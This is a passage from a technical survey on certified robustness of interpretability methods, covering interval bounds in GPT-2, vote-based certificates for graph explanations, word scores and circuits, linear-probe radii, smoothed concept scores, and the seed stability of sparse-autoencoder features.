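Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector by the spread of its entries, also loosens the bounds. If a vector can move a distance ρ in any direction, any single entry can change by nearly ρ, but the entries can't all change that much at once. Bounding the entries separately doesn't account for this limit. In GPT-2 small, where the vectors have 768 entries, it overestimates the quadratic term in the variance by a factor of 767.

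Ataei measured the combined effect of attention scores and softmax on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. When each token's normalized vector could move by 0.1% of its length, plain intervals typically overshot the true maximum by 7 times the head's whole range of outputs, linear bounds by 8% of the range, and Ataei's method by 1%. With movements of 1%, plain intervals overshot by 19 times the range, linear bounds by 2.2 times, and Ataei's method by 10%. Ataei's method took about 22 seconds per head, while the linear bounds took a fraction of a second.

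Linear bounds also become much looser over a whole transformer block. Ataei predicted that bounds on the error of a block's linear approximation would be too large by a median factor of 140, and the measured bounds were somewhat larger.

These bounds cover the output of a head or block, but a gradient attribution also depends on the backward pass, where attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. The slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, but the derivative of a head's output with respect to one score is a(v − y), where a is the token's attention weight, v its value and y the head's output. In the example with two tokens, v and y are both 10, so the derivative is zero. But with y in [5.4, 14.6], interval arithmetic bounds v − y between −4.6 and 4.6 and the derivative between −3.4 and 3.4. This error comes from a single head, before the backward pass reaches the queries, keys and earlier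 layers.

None of these works reports a bound on a transformer's input gradient. Ghitu and colleagues applied their sampling and attack versions to the language model BERT, but gave no interval results for it or for the image classifier ResNet-18. Their interval method worked on a seven-layer network with about 178 million weights, nearly all in one layer, so the number of weights is probably not the obstacle. Shi and colleagues designed their method to extend to other architectures, but tested it only on fully connected and convolutional networks.

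## Certifying by vote: ensembles of explanations and circuits from data subsets

Interval bounds get looser with depth because they must be computed through every layer. Voting avoids this by treating the whole interpretability method as a black box. Researchers run the method on many altered versions of its input and count how often it selects each pixel, edge or component. If a limited change to the input can affect only a few of these runs, it can change only a few votes, so a component with a large enough lead stays selected.

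The simplest kind of ensemble, which combines several explanation methods on the same image, doesn't meet this condition.

### Averaging explanation methods

In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) averaged the maps from three methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. They expected the average to be harder to manipulate because attacks on one method often work poorly on the others. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which tries to give one image the map of another. The attacker knew the network and all three methods, and attacked the average directly.

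The attack raised the correlation between the averaged map and the target by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. In another test, where the attacker tried to blank out the centre of the map, the averaged map kept 14% of the original relevance there, while single methods kept 1% to 6%.

Averaging helps, but the attacks still largely succeed. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of averaging, because the attack on the average changed the images less, with a mean squared change of 0.0013, against 0.0027 to 0.0110 for the single methods. Rieger and Hansen take this smaller change as a sign of robustness, but the attack may have been weaker.

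They also prove that if a true explanation exists, the average is closer to it than its members typically are. The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. This result does not limit what an attacker can do, because one change to the image can increase the errors of all three maps at once.

### Limiting how many votes an edit can reach

A certificate is possible when each edit can affect only some of the votes. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ensure this for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An explanation is a small set of edges, and an attacker tries to change it by adding or deleting other edges.

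XGNNCert uses a hash function to assign every possible pair of nodes to one of T groups. It then builds one subgraph for each group. Subgraph 8, for example, contains the graph's actual edges from group 8. These alone would be too sparse to explain, so XGNNCert adds every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not the graph contains it. Adding or deleting an edge from group 8 changes only subgraph 8, because every other subgraph contains either all possible edges from group 8 or none of them. So M edits change at most M subgraphs.

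A classifier labels each subgraph, and the majority label wins. An explainer then scores the edges in each subgraph with that label, and each high-scoring edge gets a vote. The final explanation consists of the k graph edges with the most votes.

Suppose there are 70 subgraphs and an explanation of five edges, and we want to guarantee that at least three of the five stay. This fails only if at least three other edges enter the top five, so it is enough to compare the third-highest vote count among the five edges, say 41, with the third-highest among the other edges, say 30. Each edit changes one subgraph, which can lower the first count by one and raise the second by one, so the gap of 11 shrinks by at most two per edit. After five edits, the first count is still at least 36 and the second at most 35. A sixth edit could reverse the order, so the certified radius is five edits.

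The rivals include edges that the graph doesn't yet contain, since the attacker could add them. The winning label also needs a sufficient lead. The guarantee involves no random sampling and holds with certainty, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't delete edges of the explanation.

On synthetic graphs where the correct explanation is a house-shaped pattern, XGNNCert guaranteed that two of the five correct edges would stay in the explanation under 6.2 arbitrary edits on average. Without the added edges, the share of correct edges in the explanation dropped from 73% to 5% even with no attack, and the certified radius was zero. Voting made the explanations less accurate on two sets of molecules, where the share of correct edges fell from 55% to 47% and from 53% to 37%. The explainer has to run once per subgraph, so 70 subgraphs take about 70 times the computation.

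*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) uses votes to certify explanations against an attacker who changes a few words to flip a text classifier's label and tries to keep the explanation from revealing those words. The classifier takes a majority vote over random subsets of the text's words. A word's score is proportional to the share of the subsets containing it that vote for the winning label.

The eight-word review "The plot was dull but I loved it" contains 28 pairs of words, and each word is in seven of them. Suppose each pair casts a vote, with 18 voting "positive" and 10 voting "negative", and no word is in more than three of the negative pairs. An attacker who replaces one word can change only the votes of its seven pairs. A negative majority requires 15 votes, so the attacker must switch at least five of those pairs to "negative". Each other word shares only one pair with the replaced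 word, so it ends up in at most four negative pairs. The replaced word is in at least five, so it must rank first in the explanation of the new label.

In general, the certificate states how many of the changed words must appear among the top e. It doesn't rule out the problem Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated, in which the explanation changes but the label doesn't. Scoring the words takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already collected the votes. Wang and Jia prove that their scores rank the words in the same order as the Shapley value, the quantity SHAP estimates.

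They tested the scores on film reviews containing backdoor triggers, which are words that an attacker has trained the classifier to respond to. The five highest-scoring words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. But they computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier instead of the vote, so the two methods explained different things.

### Circuits from random subsets of examples

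Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples that define a concept or task, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. Changing a few examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by deleting examples at random and taking a vote among the resulting circuits, using the same three labels that Anani and colleagues used for pixels.

The procedure works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example independently with probability p_del, runs the algorithm on the remaining examples, and records which components the algorithm selects. It does this 1,000 times. The procedure labels a component "in" if the algorithm selects it with probability greater than a threshold τ, and "out" if the algorithm leaves it out with probability greater than τ. Otherwise it abstains. The final circuit consists of the components labelled "in".

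The certified radius is

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of examples. The formula comes from *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which used random deletion to certify classifiers of sequences.

To see why it holds, suppose someone replaces r of the examples. With probability p_del^r, random deletion removes all r of them and leaves the same subsample as before the replacement. At worst, the component loses its votes in all the other subsamples. If its vote share was above τ, it is still above τ − (1 − p_del^r). This is at least one half when p_del^r ≥ 1.5 − τ, and taking logarithms gives the formula. Insertions and deletions do less damage than substitutions.

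For images, *Certified Circuits* uses τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1. A component with 95% of the votes keeps at least 0.95 − 0.4 = 55% after one substitution, but the guaranteed share falls to 0.95 − 0.64 = 31% after two.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that every "in" or "out" label stays the same within the radius, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. As with certified pixel maps, a component can't switch from "in" to "out" but can lose its label, so the circuit can shrink.

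### What a radius of 59 requires

The largest radius that *Certified Circuits* reports is 59 edits, for a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small. This radius required τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.99, which give log 0.55 / log 0.99 = 59.5. The circuit is for the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to complete a year range such as "from the year 1799 to the year" with a later year. In the other two tasks, IOI (indirect object identification) and the longer IOI-Hard, the model has to work out which of two people received something. Each task had only 100 prompts for finding the circuit, so a deletion rate of 99% leaves one prompt on average.

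| Circuit | Examples | p_del | τ | Radius | Average number left | Empty subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, one image class | 50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | almost none |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 | 5 | 0.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI-Hard | 100 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 42 | 1 | 37% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 50 | 1 | 37% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than with distracting text in the test | 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 59 | 1 | 37% |

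At this deletion rate, 37% of the subsamples contain no prompts, and *Certified Circuits* doesn't specify which circuit an empty subsample votes for. If it voted for the empty circuit, no component could get more than 63% of the votes, and the procedure would label nothing as "in". If the procedure redrew until it had at least one prompt, the deletions would no longer be independent, and the same argument would give a radius of only 33 substitutions. A fixed default circuit would keep the proof valid, but more than a third of the votes would not depend on the data.

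The guarantee also allows any kind of edit. A radius of 59 covers replacing 59 of the 100 prompts with recipes, but a circuit for comparing years should probably change if most of the prompts no longer mention years. The guarantee depends on the 55% of subsamples that contain none of the replaced prompts, and two thirds of those are empty. So the large radius seems to depend more on the tiny subsamples than on any stable mechanism in GPT-2.

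More examples would solve this. With 1,000 images per class and the same deletion rate, about ten images remain on average, and empty subsamples almost never occur. *Certified Circuits* reports that image circuits with a radius of 59 performed poorly when built from 50 images but outperformed ordinary circuits on every image test when built from 1,000.

### Smaller circuits at little extra cost

For GPT-2 Small, the discovery algorithm was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each of the model's 32,491 internal connections matters to the answer. Certified circuits matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits in all six tests. The largest reduction in size was on Greater-Than with distracting text, where the certified circuit used 80% fewer connections (about 260 instead of 1,300) and both circuits answered every prompt correctly. On IOI-Hard with distracting text,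 accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, with only 2% fewer connections.

For the image classifier ResNet-101, the components were feature channels. On ImageNet, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and scored 95%, whereas the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and scored 83%. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 subsamples did better than a single run but worse than the certified circuits, which suggests that dropping components with divided votes helps beyond averaging. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the dropped channels mostly responded to hands and wrists. The gains were much smaller on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where the best certified and ordinary circuits scored within about two percentage points of each other.

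Certifying a circuit also takes little extra time. Finding one ordinary ResNet-101 circuit took 1.0 seconds, and finding a certified one with 1,000 subsamples took 2.4 seconds. The algorithm scores each image once, stores the result, and combines the stored scores for each subsample. Running it from scratch 1,000 times would have taken 17 minutes. Storing scores works only for algorithms that score each example separately. *Certified Circuits* gives running times only for ResNet-101.

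### What the accuracy score measures

The image accuracies are less impressive than they look. To score a class's circuit, *Certified Circuits* sets all other channels to zero and counts how often the reduced network names that class, using only images of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would therefore get a perfect score. The test also uses each image's correct label to choose which circuit to run. The ordinary ImageNet score also comes from the same images the algorithm used to find the circuit.

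ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify. The full ResNet-101 gets 7% of them right, ordinary circuits get 60% and certified circuits 94%. A faithful circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The certified circuits can agree with the model on at most 13% of the images, because the model gets only 7% right and the circuits get only 6% wrong.

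The results on ImageNet-O support this suspicion. Its images show objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes, so any class prediction is wrong. The certified circuits still predicted their own class on 98% of these images, compared with 81% for the full model. The images evidently resemble those classes, since the full model makes this error too, but the circuits make it more often.

The image results therefore show only that the selected channels are sufficient to produce the class's name on images of that class. They don't show that the circuit can distinguish that class from others, or that the full model reaches its answers in the same way. A better test would run every circuit on images of all classes and measure how often it agrees with the full model on whether an image belongs to the circuit's class.

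This objection is weaker for GPT-2 Small, because the correct answer differs from prompt to prompt and a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same one. On the three tasks without distracting text, the model and the circuits answered every prompt correctly, so they always agreed. On IOI-Hard with distracting text, the model got 79% right and the certified circuit got 91%, so they disagreed on at least 12% of the prompts.

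A stability certificate can't show whether a circuit is faithful. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats faithfulness as a separate statistical question and computes confidence intervals for how well a circuit's causal claims hold under interventions on the network. For IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, these intervals supported some claims of high fidelity but did not support some apparent differences between methods. The results depend on which interventions the tester chooses. The solver proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* address faithfulness too.

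### When every prompt changes a little

Paraphrasing all 100 prompts counts as 100 edits, however small each one is. That exceeds even the radius of 59, so the certificate doesn't apply, although the task is the same.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of the larger Llama-3.2-1B, and compared circuits by overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. When they paraphrased the prompts, the average overlap was 0.80. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 89.

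Resampling the prompts had a larger effect than paraphrasing them. Méloux and colleagues drew new datasets of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. The average overlap was 0.56, but this includes subject–verb agreement, a task they didn't paraphrase. For the five combinations of model and task they tested both ways, the average overlap was 0.43 with resampling and 0.80 with paraphrasing.

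Resampling 100 prompts with replacement leaves out about 37 of them on average, which amounts to about 37 substitutions. The IOI circuit's certified radius is nine substitutions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a typical resample or a full set of paraphrases.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small for each prompt, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the fast gradient approximation that discovery algorithms use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The algorithms then average these noisy scores and apply a cutoff, so a small difference in the average can decide whether a connection is in the circuit.

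Voting with abstention should help with this last step, because connections near the cutoff tend to get divided votes. *Certified Circuits* reports an average overlap of 0.97 between ResNet-101 circuits from 40 runs that used the same images but different random seeds. When the researchers rediscovered the circuits on other image collections, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on ImageNet-O. They report no such test with paraphrased prompts.

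The low overlaps may partly reflect poor circuits. On average, the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, and the Llama circuits for IOI did so on about two thirds. A good circuit of that size may not exist. But for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the algorithm returned the same circuit from every resample. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

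The certificate also assumes that the discovery algorithm and its settings stay fixed. On Greater-Than with the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores and which replacement values it uses reduced the overlap to 0.09. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 Small while varying the data and the settings together. The most common connection appeared in 92% of them, so a vote over these circuits with τ = 0.95 would not label any connection "in".

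The vote could include paraphrases if we randomly reworded prompts as well as deleting some of them. But a prompt can be paraphrased in countless ways, and nothing limits how many votes an unusual wording could change. So the vote would only show how often a component appears under the sampled rewordings, as with training seeds.

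## Certifying concept scores and learned features

Concept scores and learned features have names, such as "striped" or "recipes", which makes them easy to trust. Someone who sees a "striped" score of 0.8 would probably assume that a nearly identical photograph gets a similar score. For the simplest kind of concept detector, one can calculate exactly how far the model's internal state can move before the detector's answer changes.

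### The exact radius of a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, the probe computes w·h + b and reports the concept as present when the result is positive. A change δ in the activations changes the result by w·δ, which can't exceed ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. The answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

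|w·h + b| / ‖w‖.

The radius |w·h + b|/‖w‖ is the distance from h to the probe's decision boundary. It is exact because a change of this length directly toward the boundary reaches it. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 1), w·h + b is 8 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the radius is 1.6.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove this formula and a version for perturbations that can change each entry by up to the same amount, where the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖. This sum is about 28 times ‖w‖ for a probe that spreads its weight evenly over 768 activations, but at most twice ‖w‖ for a probe that uses only four. A sparse probe can therefore tolerate much larger perturbations of this kind.

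Steunou and colleagues apply the classifier to a linear projection of the pixels, so their radius holds for the image itself. A probe inside a neural network has nonlinear layers below it, which can amplify a small change in the input. If those layers stretch changes by a factor of at most L, the input radius is at least the activation radius divided by L. With L = 1,000, the radius of 1.6 shrinks to 0.0016 at the input, which is less than half a brightness step in a single pixel. Provable limits on L tend to grow quickly with depth, for the same reasons that interval bounds get looser. Without such a limit, a radius in activation space guarantees nothing about changes to the input.

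### Averaging a concept score over noise

Adding noise to the input avoids the need to bound the layers. Take any concept score between 0 and 1, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, and call the average score p. As with the averaged scores in a smoothed saliency map, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ρ/σ when the input moves by a distance ρ. So after any such change, the average concept score lies between

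Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ρ/σ).

Suppose p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1. Then ρ/σ is 0.4 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the score stays between Φ(0.88) = 0.81 and Φ(1.68) = 0.95. Scores near 0.5 can move further. With p = 0.5, the interval is 0.34 to 0.66.

Sampling widens these intervals. With 1,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in one score by 0.043, and the interval for p = 0.9 becomes 0.75 to 0.98. With 10,000 copies, the interval is 0.79 to 0.96.

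*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) says that existing defences for pixel-level explanations, including the method of Levine and colleagues, can't be applied directly to concept-based models. But the bound still applies, because it only requires a score between 0 and 1. The top-K certificate for smoothed saliency maps also applies, with concepts in place of pixels.

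### Certified labels, measured concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts and then predicts from those scores. For example, it might score "red wing" and "hooked beak" before naming a bird species. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this design makes predictions more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used randomized smoothing to compare bottleneck models with standard classifiers built on the same network, ResNet-50.

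The images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a latent code) into a picture. Zhang and colleagues inserted a layer into the generator that represents named concepts as present or absent. They could then change a picture by shifting its latent code slightly, or by flipping some of its concepts and generating it again. They gave the resulting pictures to both classifiers.

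For shifts of the latent code, the certificate is from Cohen and colleagues. For concept flips, the smoothed classifier flips each concept with probability q and takes a majority vote. At q = 0.1, a class needs more than 94.4% of the votes to be certified against even one flip, if all the other votes could belong to one rival. This is because 90% of the draws leave a given concept alone and 10% flip it, and the two groups swap weights if an attacker flips that concept first. A class that wins every draw in the first group and 44.4% of those in the second has 94.4% of the votes before the attack but only 10% + 40% = 50% afterwards.

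Zhang and colleagues tested the models on CUB, with 200 bird species and 15 concepts, and on RIVAL-10, with ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts. They also added similar or dissimilar classes to RIVAL-10 to vary its difficulty. These are some of the average certified radii:

| Task | Kind of change | Standard classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Latent shift, σ = 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
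| CUB | Concept flips, q = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RIVAL-10 | Latent shift, σ = 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| RIVAL-10 | Concept flips, q = 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| RIVAL-10 with 10 similar classes | Concept flips, q = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| RIVAL-10 with 10 dissimilar classes | Concept flips, q = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Neither type of model is consistently more robust. On CUB, almost no image had a certificate that covered even one concept flip, which is unsurprising because flipping a single random concept changed the unsmoothed prediction more than 40% of the time. The equal radii on RIVAL-10 are also not very informative. The latent radius of 2.46σ is about the most that 1,000 samples can establish, so it mainly reflects the sample size. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the models on CUB, the bottleneck model was more robust than the standard classifier to latent shifts but less robust to concept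 flips.

All these certificates cover only the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues measured changes in the concepts but did not certify them. On RIVAL-10, latent shifts of up to 0.5 changed about 4 of the 18 concepts on average without changing either classifier's label. The average certified radius for the label was 0.74 at σ = 0.3. A prediction's certificate could therefore remain valid while several of the concepts offered to explain the prediction change.

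Some of those concept changes may be correct, though. Zhang and colleagues counted them inside the generator, so the new picture may really show a bird with a different beak, which a good bottleneck model should report. As with edits to text, a stability certificate is desirable only for input changes that preserve the concept.

Certifying the bottleneck's own concepts would take little extra work. One could record whether each concept score exceeds a threshold on each of the 1,000 noisy images, then apply the bound above to the share of images where it does. The number of concepts hardly matters, because the correction for multiple tests grows only logarithmically with it.

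*Guarding the Gate* (2024) also certifies only the label. It defends bottleneck models against backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger made of several concepts in the training data. The method divides the concepts into groups and combines classifiers into an ensemble. The ensemble's prediction provably stays the same if the trigger contains at most a certain number of concepts.

### Attempts to certify the concepts themselves

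*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) aims its guarantee at the concept scores. The method adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and then computes the scores. Denoising helps because ordinary networks perform poorly on noisy images, and it does not weaken a smoothing guarantee, which holds for any function applied after the noise. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) introduced this technique for attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer attends to each part of an image.

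Hu and colleagues' definition requires that, for every input within distance R of the original, at least a share β of the top k concepts stay in the top k and the predicted class probabilities stay close to the original ones. They prove how much noise is enough using the Rényi divergence, as Liu and colleagues did for saliency maps. The divergence of order α between the noisy versions of two inputs at distance R is αR²/(2σ²), and no later processing can increase it. The top-k condition therefore holds if losing too many of the top k concepts would require a larger divergence.

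This argument uses a divergence between two sets of scores, so the scores in each set must be nonnegative and add up to one. Attention weights meet both conditions, but Hu and colleagues define their concept scores as a linear projection of the network's features, so the scores can be negative and can have any sum. The theorem doesn't cover these scores unless one first rescales them on every noisy copy.

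The theory for attention maps has problems too. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, examined two of its theorems and could not verify either as stated. They found a counterexample to the first, which concerns the predicted class, and corrected it by requiring a strict inequality. The matching theorem for concept scores has the minor error of still allowing equality, in which case two classes can tie. The proof of the second theorem relied on a condition missing from the definition, and they replaced part of the proof with a result from Liu and colleagues. As printed, however, their new theorem sets an upper limit on the noise where the argument needs a lower one, so the condition would hold even with no noise.

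Even with these errors fixed, the guarantee would cover only very small changes. Hu and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 8 brightness steps. If the top k must stay exactly the same, the formula gives a radius of at most about 1.2σ, however clear the ranking is. That is equivalent to changing one colour value by about 9 steps. In the experiments, the attacker could change every colour value by 6 to 10 steps, so the guarantee would not cover these attacks and the reported stability is only an experimental result.

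The measured gains vary across datasets. Under 6-step attacks, the method reduced the relative change in the concept vector from 34% to 14% on skin images, but only from 36% to 33% on retinal scans. On lung scans, the change was still 56%, down from 68%. On three of the four datasets, denoising without added noise produced most of the improvement. The certificate depends on the added noise, so these gains are weak evidence that the mechanism behind the certificate makes the scores more stable.

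Kurek and colleagues broadly confirmed the experimental results for attention maps. They used the maps to separate objects from the background in attacked images. With the strongest method from the original study, denoised smoothing raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 73% to 77% on one transformer and from 68% to 79% on another. But it lowered the share from 66% to 60% for raw attention weights on the second transformer. These tests averaged only two noisy copies per image, far too few to certify anything, and the running time still increased more than tenfold in some cases. Kurek and colleagues also object to the word "faithful" in the original title because the definition mostly concerns stability.

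Other recent work measures the stability of concepts without certifying it, or certifies it against a different kind of change. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the sets of active concepts before and after 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and simulated weather. The overlap was 0.3 higher on average than for a baseline. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) certifies concept rankings in five language models. It computes an interval for each score to prove that a concept in the top ten stays there when an approximation replaces the direct calculation. The guarantee covers errors from the approximation, but not changes to the text.

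### Sparse autoencoder features when one word changes

The features of a sparse autoencoder have exact radii in activation space because each one works much like a linear probe. In the simplest design, a feature is active when w·h + b is positive, so the probe formula applies. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the k features with the highest values. An active feature stays active as long as its value exceeds that of every inactive feature. Its margin over each inactive feature is a linear function of h, so dividing each margin by the length of the difference between the two features' weight vectors and taking the smallest result gives a safe radius.

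Such a radius doesn't limit what a new word can do to h. Li and colleagues found that one token can change a sparse autoencoder's apparent features, in tests on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. In the worst cases they found, only about 20–30% of the most active features were still among the most active after the change. In the main experiment, on Gemma2-9B, they could switch off about 90% of the individual features they selected for this test.

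To test whether the model's own representation had also changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and the miss rate didn't change for four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The broad property was therefore still readable from the activations, but the activations could still have shifted substantially, because a probe with a large margin can keep its answer after a shift that moves many features with smaller margins across their thresholds.

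Replacing one word with a synonym also changed which features were active, with an average overlap of 66–73% between the sets before and after. But none of the individual features Li and colleagues tracked in this experiment switched on or off. They had selected features with the highest or lowest activations, which are usually far from the threshold. A certificate restricted to synonyms could therefore succeed for strongly active features and abstain on borderline ones. For the original autoencoder, a certificate covering any one-token change to the input would fail for most of the features they tested.

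Random masking offers a way around this. If each word is visible in only a quarter of the masks, replacing one word can change at most a quarter of the votes, as in the method of Xue and colleagues. A feature that is active on 80% of masks must therefore stay active on at least 55%. This guarantee would hold for the vote, but the language model would receive only a quarter of the text each time, so the feature might reveal little about how the model processes the whole sentence.

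### Features that depend on the training seed

These certificates all apply to a fixed autoencoder. Retraining it on the same activations with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary (the set of directions that the features represent).

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

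These shares depend on the autoencoder's design. In an autoencoder with a simple ReLU and a sparsity penalty, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%.

Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. However, a convincing description does not show that a feature will reappear. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

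The unstable features differed between runs but occupied similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run learns different directions within the same region. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but it may not explain all of them in real models. In GPT-2, the unstable features span the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane.

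Even with a fixed dictionary, there may be several ways to describe the same activation. Suppose a dictionary in the plane contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, but it is also √2 times the third. An autoencoder that allows two active features can reconstruct the point exactly with either description. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

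They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs give approximately the same dictionary and the same activations, apart from the order and signs of the features. Their main theorem gives sufficient conditions. The reconstruction error must be low, the data must contain enough different combinations of features, and the directions that occur together must be close to perpendicular. More precisely, take the features that are active on either of two typical inputs. For any vector z of activations for these features, the dictionary D must roughly preserve its length:

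(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

In the example with three directions, z = (1, 1, −√2) has length 2, but Dz is zero, so the condition fails for any δ below 1. When the condition holds, and two descriptions both reconstruct the same activation with an error of at most ε, their difference has a length of at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

On artificial data, one of Nelson and colleagues' modified autoencoders came close to this ideal, with its active features overlapping by 0.997 between runs. On the language model Pythia-160M, the overlap was only 0.40 for a standard TopK autoencoder, or about 23 shared features out of 40. Allowing negative activations raised it to 0.63. The version that did best on artificial data reached only 0.38, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the models tested on Pythia. The theorem guarantees agreement as the error approaches zero, and real autoencoders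 are still some way from zero error. The theorem also gives no numerical bound to report for a particular feature.

A certificate for one dictionary applies to changes in the input while the encoder and dictionary stay fixed, so it can't cover these differences. Suppose a certificate proves that feature 301, labelled "recipes", stays active after any one-word replacement in a text. A second autoencoder of equal quality may have no such feature, or may represent the same text with two others. The certificate is still valid for feature 301 of the first autoencoder, but it doesn't establish that the language model itself uses "recipes" as a unit.

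As with feature rankings, we can only state how often a result holds across seeds. If a feature chosen in advance reappears in all 95 other runs, we can be 95% confident that it would reappear in at least 96.9% of new ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across runs. After brief training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. For features that don't recur, one could report how much of an activation lies in the subspace they share. This amount can't change by more than the activation does, and it should vary less between seeds, but it doesn't identify which feature is active.

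## What has been certified on language models, and the computing cost

Nearly all certified interpretations of language models concern networks with about 100 million parameters. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a network of this size after rebuilding much of it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a solver to bound the errors of sparse autoencoders and similar networks in single layers of GPT-2 and four newer models. The largest of these, Gemma 2 2B, has about 2.6 billion parameters and appears to be the largest model with a guarantee of this kind.

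| Model | Parameters | Interpretation output | Guarantee | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 110 million | Word scores for a vote | Changed words appear among the highest scores | Wang and Jia |
| RoBERTa | about 125 million | Selected words | Prediction survives every addition of up to r words, after smoothing | Xue and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | about 125 million | Selected words | Prediction survives a measured share of additions | Jin and colleagues |
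| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | Circuit | List of connections survives edits to the examples | *Certified Circuits* |
| Rebuilt GPT-2 Small | about 124 million | Circuit with three connections | Four properties on 1,280 prompts | Somani |
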